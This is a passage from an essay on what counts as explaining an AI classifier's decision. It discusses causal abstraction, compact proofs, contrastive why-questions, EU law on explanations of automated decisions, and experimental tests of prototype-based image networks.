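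The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld connects simplicity with understanding. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe his view, people understand a series of observations if they have a more concise account from which they could reproduce the observations or predict new ones. Suppose two engineers want to remember how the feeder classifier labelled 10,000 photographs. One has to store all 10,000 labels, while the other knows how the label depends on the feeder and can work out each one by looking at the photograph. In Wilkenfeld's terms, the second engineer understands the classifier better.

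### Intervening before and after simplifying

Researchers who propose a simple account of how a network works need to check that the account is true of the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) ask in *Causal Abstraction* when a transparent algorithm faithfully simplifies a network's low-level details and when it is only plausible.

Their answer compares two models. Let L be the network and H the simple algorithm, each consisting of variables and rules for calculating some of them from others. A map τ translates a complete state of the network into a state of the algorithm. A second map, ω, translates interventions. If an engineer forces certain units in the network to take certain values, ω gives the corresponding change to the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that the maps cover,

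τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)).

On the left, the engineer intervenes on the network, runs it, and translates the result. On the right, the engineer translates the intervention first, applies it to the algorithm, and runs the algorithm. Both procedures must produce the same state.

A simplified version of an example from Geiger, Harding and Icard shows the definition at work. The algorithm receives four inputs, each 0 or 1. It sets B₁ to 1 if the first two inputs are equal and to 0 if not, and sets B₂ in the same way for the last two. Its answer, C, is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. The network has no variable for "equal". It calculates

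- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁);
- h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃);
- g₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄) and g₂ = max(0, h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂);
- y = g₁ + g₂.

The map τ leaves the inputs as they are. It sets B₁ to 1 if h₁ = h₂, B₂ to 1 if h₃ = h₄, and C to 1 if y = 0.

For the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the network computes h₁ = 1 and 0 for the other three h units, so g₁ = 1 and y = 1. These values translate into B₁ = 0, B₂ = 1 and C = 0, which match the algorithm's values. Suppose an engineer keeps the same input but sets h₁ to 0, the value it would have had if the first two inputs had matched. This changes y to 0, which translates into C = 1. The corresponding change in the algorithm is to set B₁ to 1. Since B₂ is already 1, this also gives C = 1.

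The algorithm is simpler than the calculation because it merges variables (h₁ and h₂ become B₁), merges values (it does not matter which of two unequal inputs was larger), and drops variables (nothing corresponds to g₁ and g₂). It is less detailed but entirely correct. Geiger and colleagues show that every abstraction of this type combines these operations.

It is correct only within limits, however. If the input is (1, 0, 1, 0) and the engineer forces h₁ to 5, a value that no input produces, then y is 4 and the network's answer translates into C = 0. The algorithm would give C = 1, because both pairs are unequal. The maps for this kind of abstraction therefore cover only values that can arise from real inputs. An engineer who needs to know what a network would do if its units were damaged may have to use the full calculation.

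For the bird classifier, we could propose an algorithm with one intermediate variable, F, which is 1 if the photograph shows a prominent feeder. It answers "cardinal" if F is 1 and "tanager" if F is 0. To test it, an engineer can run the feeder classifier on the photograph without a feeder and replace the coordinates (6, 8) with the (3, 4) from the earlier photograph. The label changes to "cardinal", as it does in the algorithm when someone sets F to 1. The plumage classifier fails a simpler test. Removing the feeder from the photograph sets F to 0, so the algorithm gives "tanager", but the classifier still gives "cardinal". The algorithm therefore distinguishes two classifiers that the comparison account could not, though it is equally short.

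We can't expect an algorithm to agree exactly with a large network. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes mechanistic interpretability in practice as aiming for approximate causal abstraction. One way to measure the approximation is to copy values from one run into another many times and report how often the network and the algorithm agree.

### Understanding measured by the length of a proof

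If good explanations are short, it should be possible to measure how much a particular explanation shortens the calculation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* by proving how accurate a network is. They reasoned that people who understand how a network works should be able to prove its accuracy without trying every input.

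Researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. The networks had the same design but different random starting weights. On average, they were right for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

Gross and colleagues then examined how the networks did it. A part called the attention head gives each of the four numbers a weight, and larger numbers get much more. Raising a number by one multiplies its weight relative to the others by about 3.4, so a 20 gets about 40 times as much weight as a 17. The network then copies the number that gets most of the attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers deleted the part of the attention calculation that depends on position, average accuracy barely changed.

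Each proof consists of a program that reads the weights and calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy, and an argument that the guarantee holds for any network of this design. The researchers estimated a proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations its program performs, since a complete written proof would include a record of the program's run. They tried 102 strategies. The table gives averages over the 151 networks for the baseline and two other strategies.

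| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input, which amounts to collecting all the traces and requires no understanding. The cubic proof (whose length grows with the cube of the number of possible values) uses the fact that the calculation splits into separate paths. It can therefore check only inputs with at most three different numbers and infer the results for the rest. The sub-cubic proof uses the whole interpretation. The network gives small numbers so little attention that the proof can treat all those well below the largest as one group and assume the worst case for them.

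The last column shows how many more numbers someone would need to describe the network's behaviour fully, if the proof's assumptions are right. Shorter proofs tended to require fewer additional numbers. Gross and colleagues also found that proofs that replaced the attention calculation with a simpler one gave better guarantees for the networks that the replacement fitted more closely. In the clearest case, closeness of fit accounted for about 41% of the variation. They describe the evidence for these links as suggestive.

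The guarantee of 70.2% is low because the proof assumes that everything the interpretation leaves out does as much damage as it possibly could. It does not mean that the interpretation is wrong about three inputs in ten, and the networks were just as accurate as before. The guarantee also fell as the proof got simpler. The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Making the proof another sixteen times shorter lowers the guarantee by another 25 points.

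The method provides only limited evidence for the view. Gross and colleagues used a very simple task, and they acknowledge that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights. A proof about accuracy also covers all inputs. It is shorter than all their traces combined, but this doesn't establish whether the explanation of a single decision has to be shorter than that decision's own trace.

Gross later worked with Wu, Jaburi and Drori to apply the method to networks trained on group operations, which are abstract relatives of addition. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, Wu and colleagues (2024) noticed that two earlier teams had given apparently valid explanations of the same network that contradicted each other. Proofs offer a way to compare such explanations, because each one must yield a guarantee that can be proved. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that compact proofs reflect more of the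 explanatory virtues than the other methods they assess, but they add that nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger networks.

### Short but useless, long but irreducible

Understanding must involve more than compression. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves point out that a zip file does not obviously give anyone more understanding than the original file. If an engineer compressed the bird's trace to a tenth of its size, the result would be even harder to read. Similarly, ResNet's parameters are a far more compact description of its behaviour than the traces for all the photographs it could classify, yet people find the parameters opaque.

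Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply that explanations are compressions that help people understand. This is sensible, but it means that shortness no longer determines which descriptions explain. If two descriptions are equally short, the better one uses terms that people can understand and apply. The inequality 3x + 5y < 41 is as short as 3a + 5b > 17, but a user learns much less from it.

Some behaviour cannot be compressed. Suppose someone labels 1,000 photographs "cardinal" or "tanager" by tossing a coin, and a network learns all the labels. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of labels and fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ descriptions shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one list in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. Almost certainly, then, no short rule reproduces the labels the network has learned. If explanations must be simpler than what they explain, the labels as a whole have no explanation. A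 defender of the trace can say that each label still has one, namely the calculation that produced it. That seems a better description than calling the labels inexplicable.

Classifiers that work on new photographs cannot be like this throughout, because they must have learned some regularity that holds beyond their training data. But they may rely on regularities in some places and on memorized cases or noise in others. Gross and colleagues had this difficulty with their very small networks. They simplified each of several tables of weights separately and assumed that the resulting errors combined in the worst way. The total error they had to allow for was then orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short description that people could follow would explain why the real errors stayed so much smaller.

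Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that things will turn out better, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of certain intelligent systems, given enough time and good tools, while in its weak form they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for the principle, but say that mechanistic interpretability would face insurmountable obstacles if even the weak form were false. The main threat to the principle is what they call alien concepts, which a network depends on and people could never grasp. So if the view in this section is right, whether a classifier's decisions have explanations depends partly on whether networks learn such concepts, which is an open question.

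Simplifying an explanation can also make it false for the case someone is asking about. Most users would find "the classifier outputs 'cardinal' when there is a feeder" easier to understand than the inequality. But a photograph with a small, blurred feeder, for which a and b are both 1, lands at (5, 7). That is 1.4 from the tanager and 4.5 from the nearest cardinal, so the classifier outputs "tanager". The shorter rule fits the typical photograph but is wrong about this one. Rudin's objection to imitation models also applies here, since a rule that is right about nine photographs in ten may mislead someone asking about the tenth.

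### More than one right level

People who say that the trace is at the wrong level usually assume that some other level is the right one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi come close to assuming this. They believe that each network that generalizes well contains a single ideal explanation of its behaviour, in terms of the structures the network has learned, and that researchers should try to recover it.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the assumption that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. Life scientists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, levels that often fit inside one another. One neuroscientist may treat a neuron's firing as a simple step in a larger mechanism, while another explains the same firing by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. Neither level is more mechanistic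 or more real. Williams and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a division by how well it helps them understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene, and that different divisions may suit different aims.

If they are right, the multiplications in the encoder are one level of mechanism, the units that together respond to feeders are another, and the rule linking feeders to cardinals is a third. "The encoder detects a feeder" is one step in explaining the label, and an engineer can explain that step by going down a level.

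This makes it hard to argue that an explanation must always be simpler than the calculation. If a flipped bit of the kind Creel describes caused the label "tanager", no account of how the classifier normally works would explain that run. An engineer would need the record of the individual calculations.

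## The view that explanation depends on who asks and why

Some philosophers think an explanation answers somebody's question, so we can't judge whether the full trace or the comparison account explains a decision until we know what the person asked. An engineer looking for a flipped bit needs the record of individual calculations, while a user who wonders about the feeder needs a sentence about feeders.

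### Why-questions and their contrasts

Bas van Fraassen gave this view its best-known form in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He pointed out that people can use the same sentence to ask different questions. Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may want to know why Adam ate it rather than someone else, why he chose the apple rather than another fruit, or why he ate it rather than throwing it away.

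For van Fraassen, a why-question has three parts:

- **Topic:** the fact that the person asks about.
- **Contrast class:** the topic together with the alternatives the person has in mind.
- **Relevance relation:** the kind of connection to the topic that something must have to count as a reason.

An answer has the form "P, rather than the alternatives, because A". It is correct only if P is true, the alternatives are false, A is true, and A has the right kind of connection to P and the alternatives.

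For the bird classifier, the topic is that it answered "cardinal". The distances of 1 and 5 are a good answer if the alternative is "tanager", but they are irrelevant if it is "blue jay", because the designer stored no blue jays and the classifier could not have given that label even to a photograph of one. Someone may also ask why this photograph received the label "cardinal" when another photograph of the same bird received "tanager". For the feeder classifier, the answer would be that only one of the photographs shows a feeder.

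Two people can also have the same contrast in mind but want different kinds of reason. When an engineer asks why the classifier chose "cardinal" and not "tanager", the relevant reasons may be earlier steps in the calculation, which the trace contains. A birdwatcher asking the same question may want to know which features of the photograph led to the choice. The trace does not explain that until someone has worked out what the coordinates respond to. If van Fraassen is right, Erasmus and colleagues and their critics may therefore both be right, about different questions.

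Van Fraassen even thought that a shadow could sometimes explain the height of what casts it. In his story, a man builds a tower high enough for its shadow to reach a certain terrace at sunset, so mentioning the shadow can answer the question of why the tower is so high. His critics reply that the builder's wish, rather than the shadow itself, explains the height.

Tim Miller applied ideas of this kind to AI in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of philosophical and psychological research on how people explain things to each other. He reports that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, even if they don't mention the alternative. They also expect one or two causes, selected from a great many. In his example, a program identifies arthropods in pictures. Someone asks why it chose "spider" and not "beetle", and it replies that the animal has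 eight legs, while beetles have six. The person objects that an octopus can have eight legs too. The program should then reply that it classifies only arthropods.

Miller's program can give these answers because it has a variable for the number of legs. The bird classifier has only coordinates, and choosing a contrast does not show what those coordinates measure.

### Four questions about the cardinal

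The comparison account explains why the classifier's output was "cardinal" and not "tanager", at least for the last step. The nearest cardinal is at distance 1, and the tanager is at distance 5.

**Why is the distance to the first cardinal 1?** The comparison account gives the number but doesn't explain where it comes from. The trace shows how the encoder calculated the 4 when it put the new photograph at (3, 4), and that it put the stored one at (3, 3). A fuller answer depends on which features the encoder measures. With the plumage encoder, the distance is 1 because the new bird's wings are a little darker than the stored bird's. The feeder encoder starts the second coordinate at 8 and subtracts more for a sharper feeder. It subtracted 4 for the new photograph and 5 for the stored one, so the distance is 1 because the new photograph's feeder is a little less sharp.

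An engineer checking whether the code is correct could use the comparison account to find a fault in the last step, such as choosing the largest distance instead of the smallest. The account would not reveal a wrong sign in the encoder, because the distances would still look ordinary. The engineer could find the wrong sign in the full trace, but only by knowing what that line of code was supposed to calculate, because a trace records faulty and correct instructions in the same way.

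**Would another photograph get a different label?** The comparison account partly answers this. If a second photograph is at distance d from the first, it is at most 1 + d from the first cardinal and at least 5 − d from the tanager, so the label stays "cardinal" whenever d is less than 2. But a birdwatcher cannot tell from this which changes to a photograph move it by less than 2. Removing the feeder, for example, moves it by 5 in the feeder encoder and not at all in the plumage encoder.

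### Questions that go with a job

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) sorts questions about AI systems by the roles of the people who ask them. He starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity: a system is opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all the elements that matter for knowing about it. He adds that different elements matter to different people, so one system can be transparent to an engineer but opaque to a customer.

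His main example is a program that estimates the risk of lending to a bank's customers. He takes the roles from a classification by Tomsett and colleagues and matches them with questions from Marr's levels.

| Role | At the bank | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Teller who enters the data and receives the result | What does the program do? |
| Executor | Employee who decides on the loan | Why does it do that? |
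| Decision-subject | Applicant | Why does it do that? |
| Data-subject | Earlier customer whose data helped train the program | Why does it do that? |
| Examiner | Regulator or auditor | Why does it do that? |
| Creator | Engineer | How does it do that, and where in the machine? |

In Zednik's special sense of "why", answering a why-question means connecting the program's behaviour with recognizable things in the world, such as an applicant's income. He illustrates this with a famous and probably untrue story about a network trained to distinguish friendly tanks from enemy ones. The photographs of friendly tanks all showed sunny weather and those of enemy tanks all showed clouds, so the network learned to tell sunny weather from cloudy weather. An operator could list its correct labels without noticing the problem, but an officer deciding whether to fire needs to know that the labels depend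 on the weather.

A map of the pixels that mattered most might have revealed the clouds, because people recognize clouds. Zednik accepts that such maps are less useful when a network relies on subtle properties that people do not recognize. The problem of opaque features therefore remains even when the question is matched to the person.

According to Zednik, even engineers rarely want the raw trace. He compares citing single weights and activations to explaining thought by the interactions of individual neurons. He prefers studies like one by Hupkes and colleagues on networks that evaluate expressions such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) from left to right. A network might work out the inner bracket first, in which case it should hold the value −1 just after reading the 3. Or it might keep a running total, changing signs where the brackets require it, and hold 5 − 2 + 3 = 6 at the same point. The researchers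 trained probes to read these values from the networks' internal activity and found a better match with the running total. A trace would contain all of that activity, but none of it would be labelled as a running total.

Zednik's matching of questions to roles is a useful guide, but people sometimes ask questions outside their roles. A refused applicant may suspect a fault in the program and so be as interested as any engineer in how it works. Zednik thinks it is reasonable for European law to give applicants answers only about why they were refused, since they own their data, while the company owns the program's data structures. That may be a good reason to keep the structures private, but the applicant might still learn something from them.

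### Explaining the world with a classifier

A scientist may use a classifier to learn about birds and care about its decisions only for that purpose. Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, published online in 2019, is about this kind of use. She argues that a model can help people understand something in the world even if they know little about how the model works inside. In her view, the more serious obstacle is *link uncertainty*, her term for a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

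Sullivan compares two deep networks that classify photographs. The first identifies skin cancer. Doctors already have a great deal of evidence linking a mole's appearance to whether it is cancerous, so Sullivan thinks this network can add to their understanding. The second, its developers claim, infers people's sexual orientation from their faces. They related their results to a theory about prenatal hormones, but there is little evidence for the connection, and the network may have picked up differences in grooming or pose. Both networks are opaque in much the same way, so opacity cannot account for the difference between them.

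Similarly, an ornithologist might take the feeder classifier's success as a sign that cardinals visit feeders more often than tanagers do, but it might only reflect where photographers like to stand. Examining the classifier's calculations more closely couldn't settle this, whereas watching feeders for a few weeks would help a lot. Those observations would be useless to a user who wants to know why one photograph received its label.

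Sullivan still requires people to know something about what the model does at a high level, and her examples suggest that this requirement is quite demanding. The medical evidence about moles supports the cancer network only if the network responds to moles. If it responded instead to the rulers that dermatologists sometimes place beside suspicious moles, the evidence would be just as strong, but the network would add nothing to it. So evidence about the world matters more than a complete record, but researchers still need to know roughly which features the network uses.

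### What European law requires

Courts have had to decide what kind of explanation people affected by automated decisions should get. The leading European case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, which had found her insufficiently creditworthy.

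The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in CK's position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The company sent her a score and said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, but claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had told her too little. CK could not get the ruling enforced, and a court in Vienna eventually asked the Court of Justice what the company had to tell her.

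The Viennese court had consulted an expert, who recommended giving CK the data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information. This would have come close to a full trace, with other people's results added for comparison.

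The Court of Justice held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used in the decision. The Court based this on the explanation's purpose, which is to help people use their rights under the GDPR to express their point of view about an automated decision and to contest it. They can't do so effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision.

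For the same reason, the Court ruled that a company does not meet its obligation by sending "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or by describing every step of the decision in detail. Neither would be "a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation". The company also can't excuse itself by saying that its calculations are too complex to explain.

The Court suggested that one acceptable method is to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. The feeder classifier shows what such information might look like. For the original photograph, the encoder starts from (6, 8) and subtracts 3 for the feeder's size and 4 for its sharpness. With the size unchanged, the label would have been "tanager" if the encoder had subtracted less than about 1.4 for sharpness. Subtracting 1, for example, would put the photograph at (3, 7), which is 3.2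 from the tanager and 3.6 from the nearest cardinal. With the sharpness unchanged, the label would have been "cardinal" however small the feeder was. These two statements are much shorter than the trace and more useful to someone who wants a different result, but an engineer could write them only after finding out what the coordinates respond to.

The Court decided that a description of every step is the wrong thing to give CK, but its judgment does not settle the philosophical dispute. Erasmus and colleagues could point out that the Court required a concise and intelligible explanation, so a description of every step may still be an explanation of another sort.

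The EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to ask an organization that used an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring but not critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

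It is less clear when people can start to use this right. *Article 113* set 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date, which covers Article 86. The amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, kept that date but postponed the rules for classifying these systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since August 2026, but it may have little practical effect before December 2027 because it depends on a classification that does not apply yet. The Act will also exempt most high-risk systems already in use by then unless their designs change significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

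Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 may therefore remain secondary to the GDPR. In a case like CK's, the judgment already gives the person more detailed guidance about what to expect.

### When a satisfying answer is false

If the person who asks decides what counts as an explanation, a false answer might pass as one. Suppose a user asks why an app labeled a bird a cardinal, and the maker replies that the app recognized the red plumage and the crest. The user can see both in the photograph and is satisfied. But if the app uses the feeder encoder, the reply is false, and it will mislead the user about the next photograph.

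Van Fraassen's account rules out this reply because an answer must be true. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon argued in 1987 that a true answer can still fail to explain. Since van Fraassen places no limits on the relevance relation, someone who believes in astrology could ask why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 and accept the accurate positions of the planets as the answer. The app's maker could similarly say only, and truthfully, that the bird has a crest, and let the user assume that the crest mattered. An explanation must therefore also cite something that made a difference to the decision.

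In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020) is more willing to give up truth, and proposes that researchers aim for understanding instead of explanation. Scientific explanations have to be true, and Páez thinks true explanations of an opaque network's decisions are usually impossible. Understanding is more flexible, because scientists can learn from idealized models that are literally false, which the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls "felicitous falsehoods". A doctor or parole officer might likewise come to understand a network through a simpler model that imitates it imperfectly, without having to become a computer scientist. Páez complains that AI researchers often build explanations for themselves instead of for people like these.

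However, his claim that true explanations are unavailable is doubtful. He argues that even someone with the training data and all the weights could not trace a decision to particular causes in the network, and mentions that training and testing involve randomness. But randomness during training does not make the finished classifier random. The bird classifier gives the same photograph the same label every time, and if a network did use random numbers while running, a full trace could record them. A true account is available, but people can't understand it. That is still a good reason to care about understanding, but a weaker reason to accept false explanations.

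The kind of falsehood people accept also matters. The rule "this classifier answers 'cardinal' when there is a prominent feeder" is an idealization. It may be wrong about borderline photographs, but it identifies what the decision depends on. The rule "this classifier answers 'cardinal' when the bird is red and has a crest" might be right about as many photographs in a particular collection, but it is wrong about what the decision depends on. Páez mentions philosophers who hold that understanding can include some false details as long as the central claims are true. Their condition would allow the rule about feeders and exclude the one about plumage.

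Most defenders of the view can accept such a condition. Páez, for example, thinks that van Fraassen's theory lacks objectivity. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) also argues that theories of explanation for AI should consider the audience, but calls for an account that is "reasonably non-subjective". The audience can choose the question and the level of detail, but whether the answer is accurate depends on the classifier's behaviour.

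CK's case shows why accuracy has to be a separate condition. The Viennese court saw clear signs that the information she had received was wrong, since it suggested that her credit was very good, yet the company's assessment had led to the refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not decide whether the information was wrong. It held that if the actual assessment differed from the one described to her, the company had to explain how it had reached the actual one, so a clear and concise account of a different calculation would not be enough.

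CK could hardly have discovered such a discrepancy in the calculation from a short explanation alone. The Court ruled that a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An expert advising that court might well ask for the formula and every step of the calculation, which would help CK herself very little.

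## Whether distances track visible likeness and settle the decision

A comparison account is short enough for most people to read, and it describes the real calculation. But it explains a label only if photographs that are close in representation space also look alike and the comparisons shown are enough to determine the label. Researchers have tested both conditions on image classifiers, mainly on ProtoPNet, which compares parts of bird photographs with 2,000 prototypes.

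### A head on the belly

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argued that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense to people only if the network's similarity scores agree with what people see. Patches that look alike should score high, and patches that score high should look alike. They ran an experiment to test each of these conditions.

To find patches that score high without looking alike, the researchers trained three ProtoPNets with different encoders on the usual 200 bird species. They took photographs that the networks classified correctly and chose a prototype that matched a sensible place, such as a head prototype that matched the bird's head. A program then altered the photograph in 40 small steps, each meant to raise the prototype's similarity to another place, such as the belly, and lower its similarity to the head. The program changed only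 those regions and could not move any colour value by more than 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, so people could not see the difference.

Afterwards, the networks matched the head prototype to the belly. In one example, the belly scored higher than the head had before. Hoffmann and colleagues count a score of 4 as very high, which by ProtoPNet's usual formula is a squared distance of only about 0.019. The labels did not change, so a user would have seen the right species with an absurd reason for it.

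They also measured how often this works. For each of 200 correctly classified photographs, they took the five prototypes with the highest scores and counted a success if the program could make at least one of them score higher in another place than in its original one. It succeeded on 99.5% of the photographs with one encoder and 93% with another. Training the networks on deliberately altered images cut these rates to 34% and 27%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs also fell, from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%.

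Noise like this doesn't appear in photographs by accident, and researchers already knew that similar methods could make networks give wrong labels. The comparison account was also faithful throughout. Still, the experiment refutes the inference Chen and colleagues relied on, that a small distance means a similar concept in the picture. It doesn't show how often that inference fails when nobody is trying to break it.

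### Compression as a clue

The other experiment is more worrying because it involves no attacker. JPEG, a common image format, saves space by discarding detail, which leaves faint patterns in the picture. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 species at random, heavily compressed all their photographs, left the other species' photographs unchanged, and trained ProtoPNets in the usual way. A similar difference in compression could arise by accident if a collector gets photographs of different species from different websites.

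Next they took test photographs of the compressed species and ran each one through the network with and without compression. People can barely tell the two versions apart. In the examples they show, the prototype that scored highest on the compressed version scored much lower on the original. The scores did not all fall in proportion, either, and other prototypes often took over the top places. Accuracy on the whole test set fell sharply when nothing in it was compressed:

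| Encoder | Compressed as in training | No compression |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The networks had learned to treat traces of compression as a sign of the species. This is a real case of the bird feeder problem, but harder to notice, because nobody would think to look for compression traces inside the box. Hoffmann and colleagues expect such faults to do more harm in medical imaging, because people are much worse at noticing an odd match between two scans than between two birds.

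Compressing a random half of the training photographs meant that compression no longer gave a clue to the species. Accuracy was then between 74% and 78% with or without compression, and the scores still changed somewhat, but less than before. Engineers can use this remedy only if they already suspect compression.

### Where the box belongs

Users judge likeness from the boxes that the software draws, but Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) argue in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that these boxes are often in the wrong place.

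Each patch in ProtoPNet's 7 × 7 grid depends on a region of the photograph called its receptive field. If every layer of an encoder computes each output from a 3 × 3 block of its inputs, an output depends on 3 × 3 pixels after one layer and 5 × 5 after two. Layers that shrink the grid make the region grow much faster. In most of the encoders that researchers had used for prototype networks, the average receptive field at the final layer covered the whole photograph, and even the smallest covered about 70% of it. A patch that seems to stand for the bird's head may therefore depend partly on the foliage in the opposite corner. The effect may be slight, but the user cannot tell from the box.

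ProtoPNet's software takes no account of this when it smoothly enlarges the grid of scores and draws a box around the highest 5% of the resulting values. Carmichael and colleagues identify several faults in the procedure:

- It assumes that the top left of the grid corresponds to the top left of the photograph. An engineer could swap the grid's rows and columns inside the network, and most of the boxes would then be in the wrong place.
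- If two distant patches have almost equal scores, a single box around both may mostly enclose things that neither of them matched.
- The smooth heat map gives the impression that the network rated each of some 50,000 pixels, when it computed only 49 scores.

Carmichael and colleagues correct the boxes in their own network, PixPNet. They restrict the encoder to designs with small receptive fields, so that each patch depends on only part of the picture. They also work out from the design exactly which pixels can affect each patch and mark those, so no pixel outside the marked region can have changed the patch's score. They report that PixPNet is about as accurate as other prototype networks and that the correction requires no extra labels.

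Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, drew the region differently, by tracing a similarity score back through the encoder's layers to the pixels. To check this method, they added noise everywhere outside the marked region. If the region contained everything that mattered, the prototype's score should have stayed the same. The results were mixed, and they concluded that ProtoPNet's prototypes depend on wider areas than the method marks.

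Even a correctly placed box would not have exposed the compression problem, because JPEG artifacts on a bird's head lie inside the box. PixPNet shows users the region the network used, but they still have to guess which feature of that region it detected.

### Training for likeness

In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues trace the mismatch to the way prototype networks learn. ProtoPNet is trained to place photographs of one class near the same prototypes, whether or not they look alike. The paper illustrates this with clip-art scenes in which two children are happy if the picture contains the sun or a dog, and sad otherwise. People would expect separate prototypes for the sun and the dog, but a network trained only to tell the happy scenes from the sad ones can use a single prototype for both. Its explanation would then present the sun and the dog as similar.

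PIP-Net is designed to learn likeness before it learns any classes. For each patch, the encoder produces one number per prototype, each between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. Training begins with two versions of the same photograph, altered in ways that people would overlook. The network should assign corresponding patches in the two versions to the same prototype. The penalty for a pair of patches is −log(u · v), where u and v are their lists of numbers and u · v is the sum of the products of corresponding entries.

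Suppose there are only two prototypes. If both patches have the numbers (0.9, 0.1), then u · v is 0.82 and the penalty is about 0.2. If one has (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), u · v is 0.18 and the penalty is about 1.7. The penalty is zero only when both patches belong entirely to the same prototype. The network could achieve this by assigning every patch to the same prototype, so another term in the training objective requires each prototype to appear in every batch of photographs. The network uses the class labels only after this stage, when it learns how much each prototype counts towards each class. No prototype may count against a class.

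PIP-Net doesn't store prototype points or measure distances to them, so its explanations don't strictly describe comparisons. But users still see a patch of the new photograph beside training patches that activated the same prototype, and they have to trust that the patches match because of the likeness they can see.

*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) still classifies by distance but fixes the geometry in advance. Each of the 200 species has its own five axes in representation space, for a total of 1,000. At every place in the photograph, the network scales its 1,000 values so that they add up to 1, which prevents one place from strongly supporting several prototypes. It keeps the highest value on each axis, along with the place it came from, and scales the resulting vector to length 1. Each species has an anchor, a fixed point equally far along each of its five axes, and the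 network chooses the species whose anchor is nearest to the vector.

OPAL correctly labelled 85.6% of the bird photographs with the encoder used for most comparisons, while the same encoder with an ordinary final layer labelled 84.2% correctly. Making the prototypes more orderly therefore did not reduce accuracy.

### Keeping to one part of the bird

In 2023, Huang and colleagues proposed two scores of whether prototypes correspond to recognizable parts. *Consistency* measures whether a prototype keeps matching the same part of the bird across test photographs of its species. A cardinal prototype is consistent if it matches the crest in nearly every photograph, but not if it matches the crest in some, a wing in others and the tail in the rest. *Stability* measures whether the prototype still matches the same part after someone adds random noise to the photograph.

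Carretero and colleagues report both scores for photographs of birds. They took some figures from earlier papers and computed the others in the same way. Higher scores are better.

| Network | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| ProtoPool | 35.7 | 58.4 |
| PIP-Net | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| OPAL | 50.5 | 75.9 |
| LucidPPN | 71.2 | 66.3 |

(ProtoPool lets several species share a prototype, and LucidPPN tries to separate colour from shape.)

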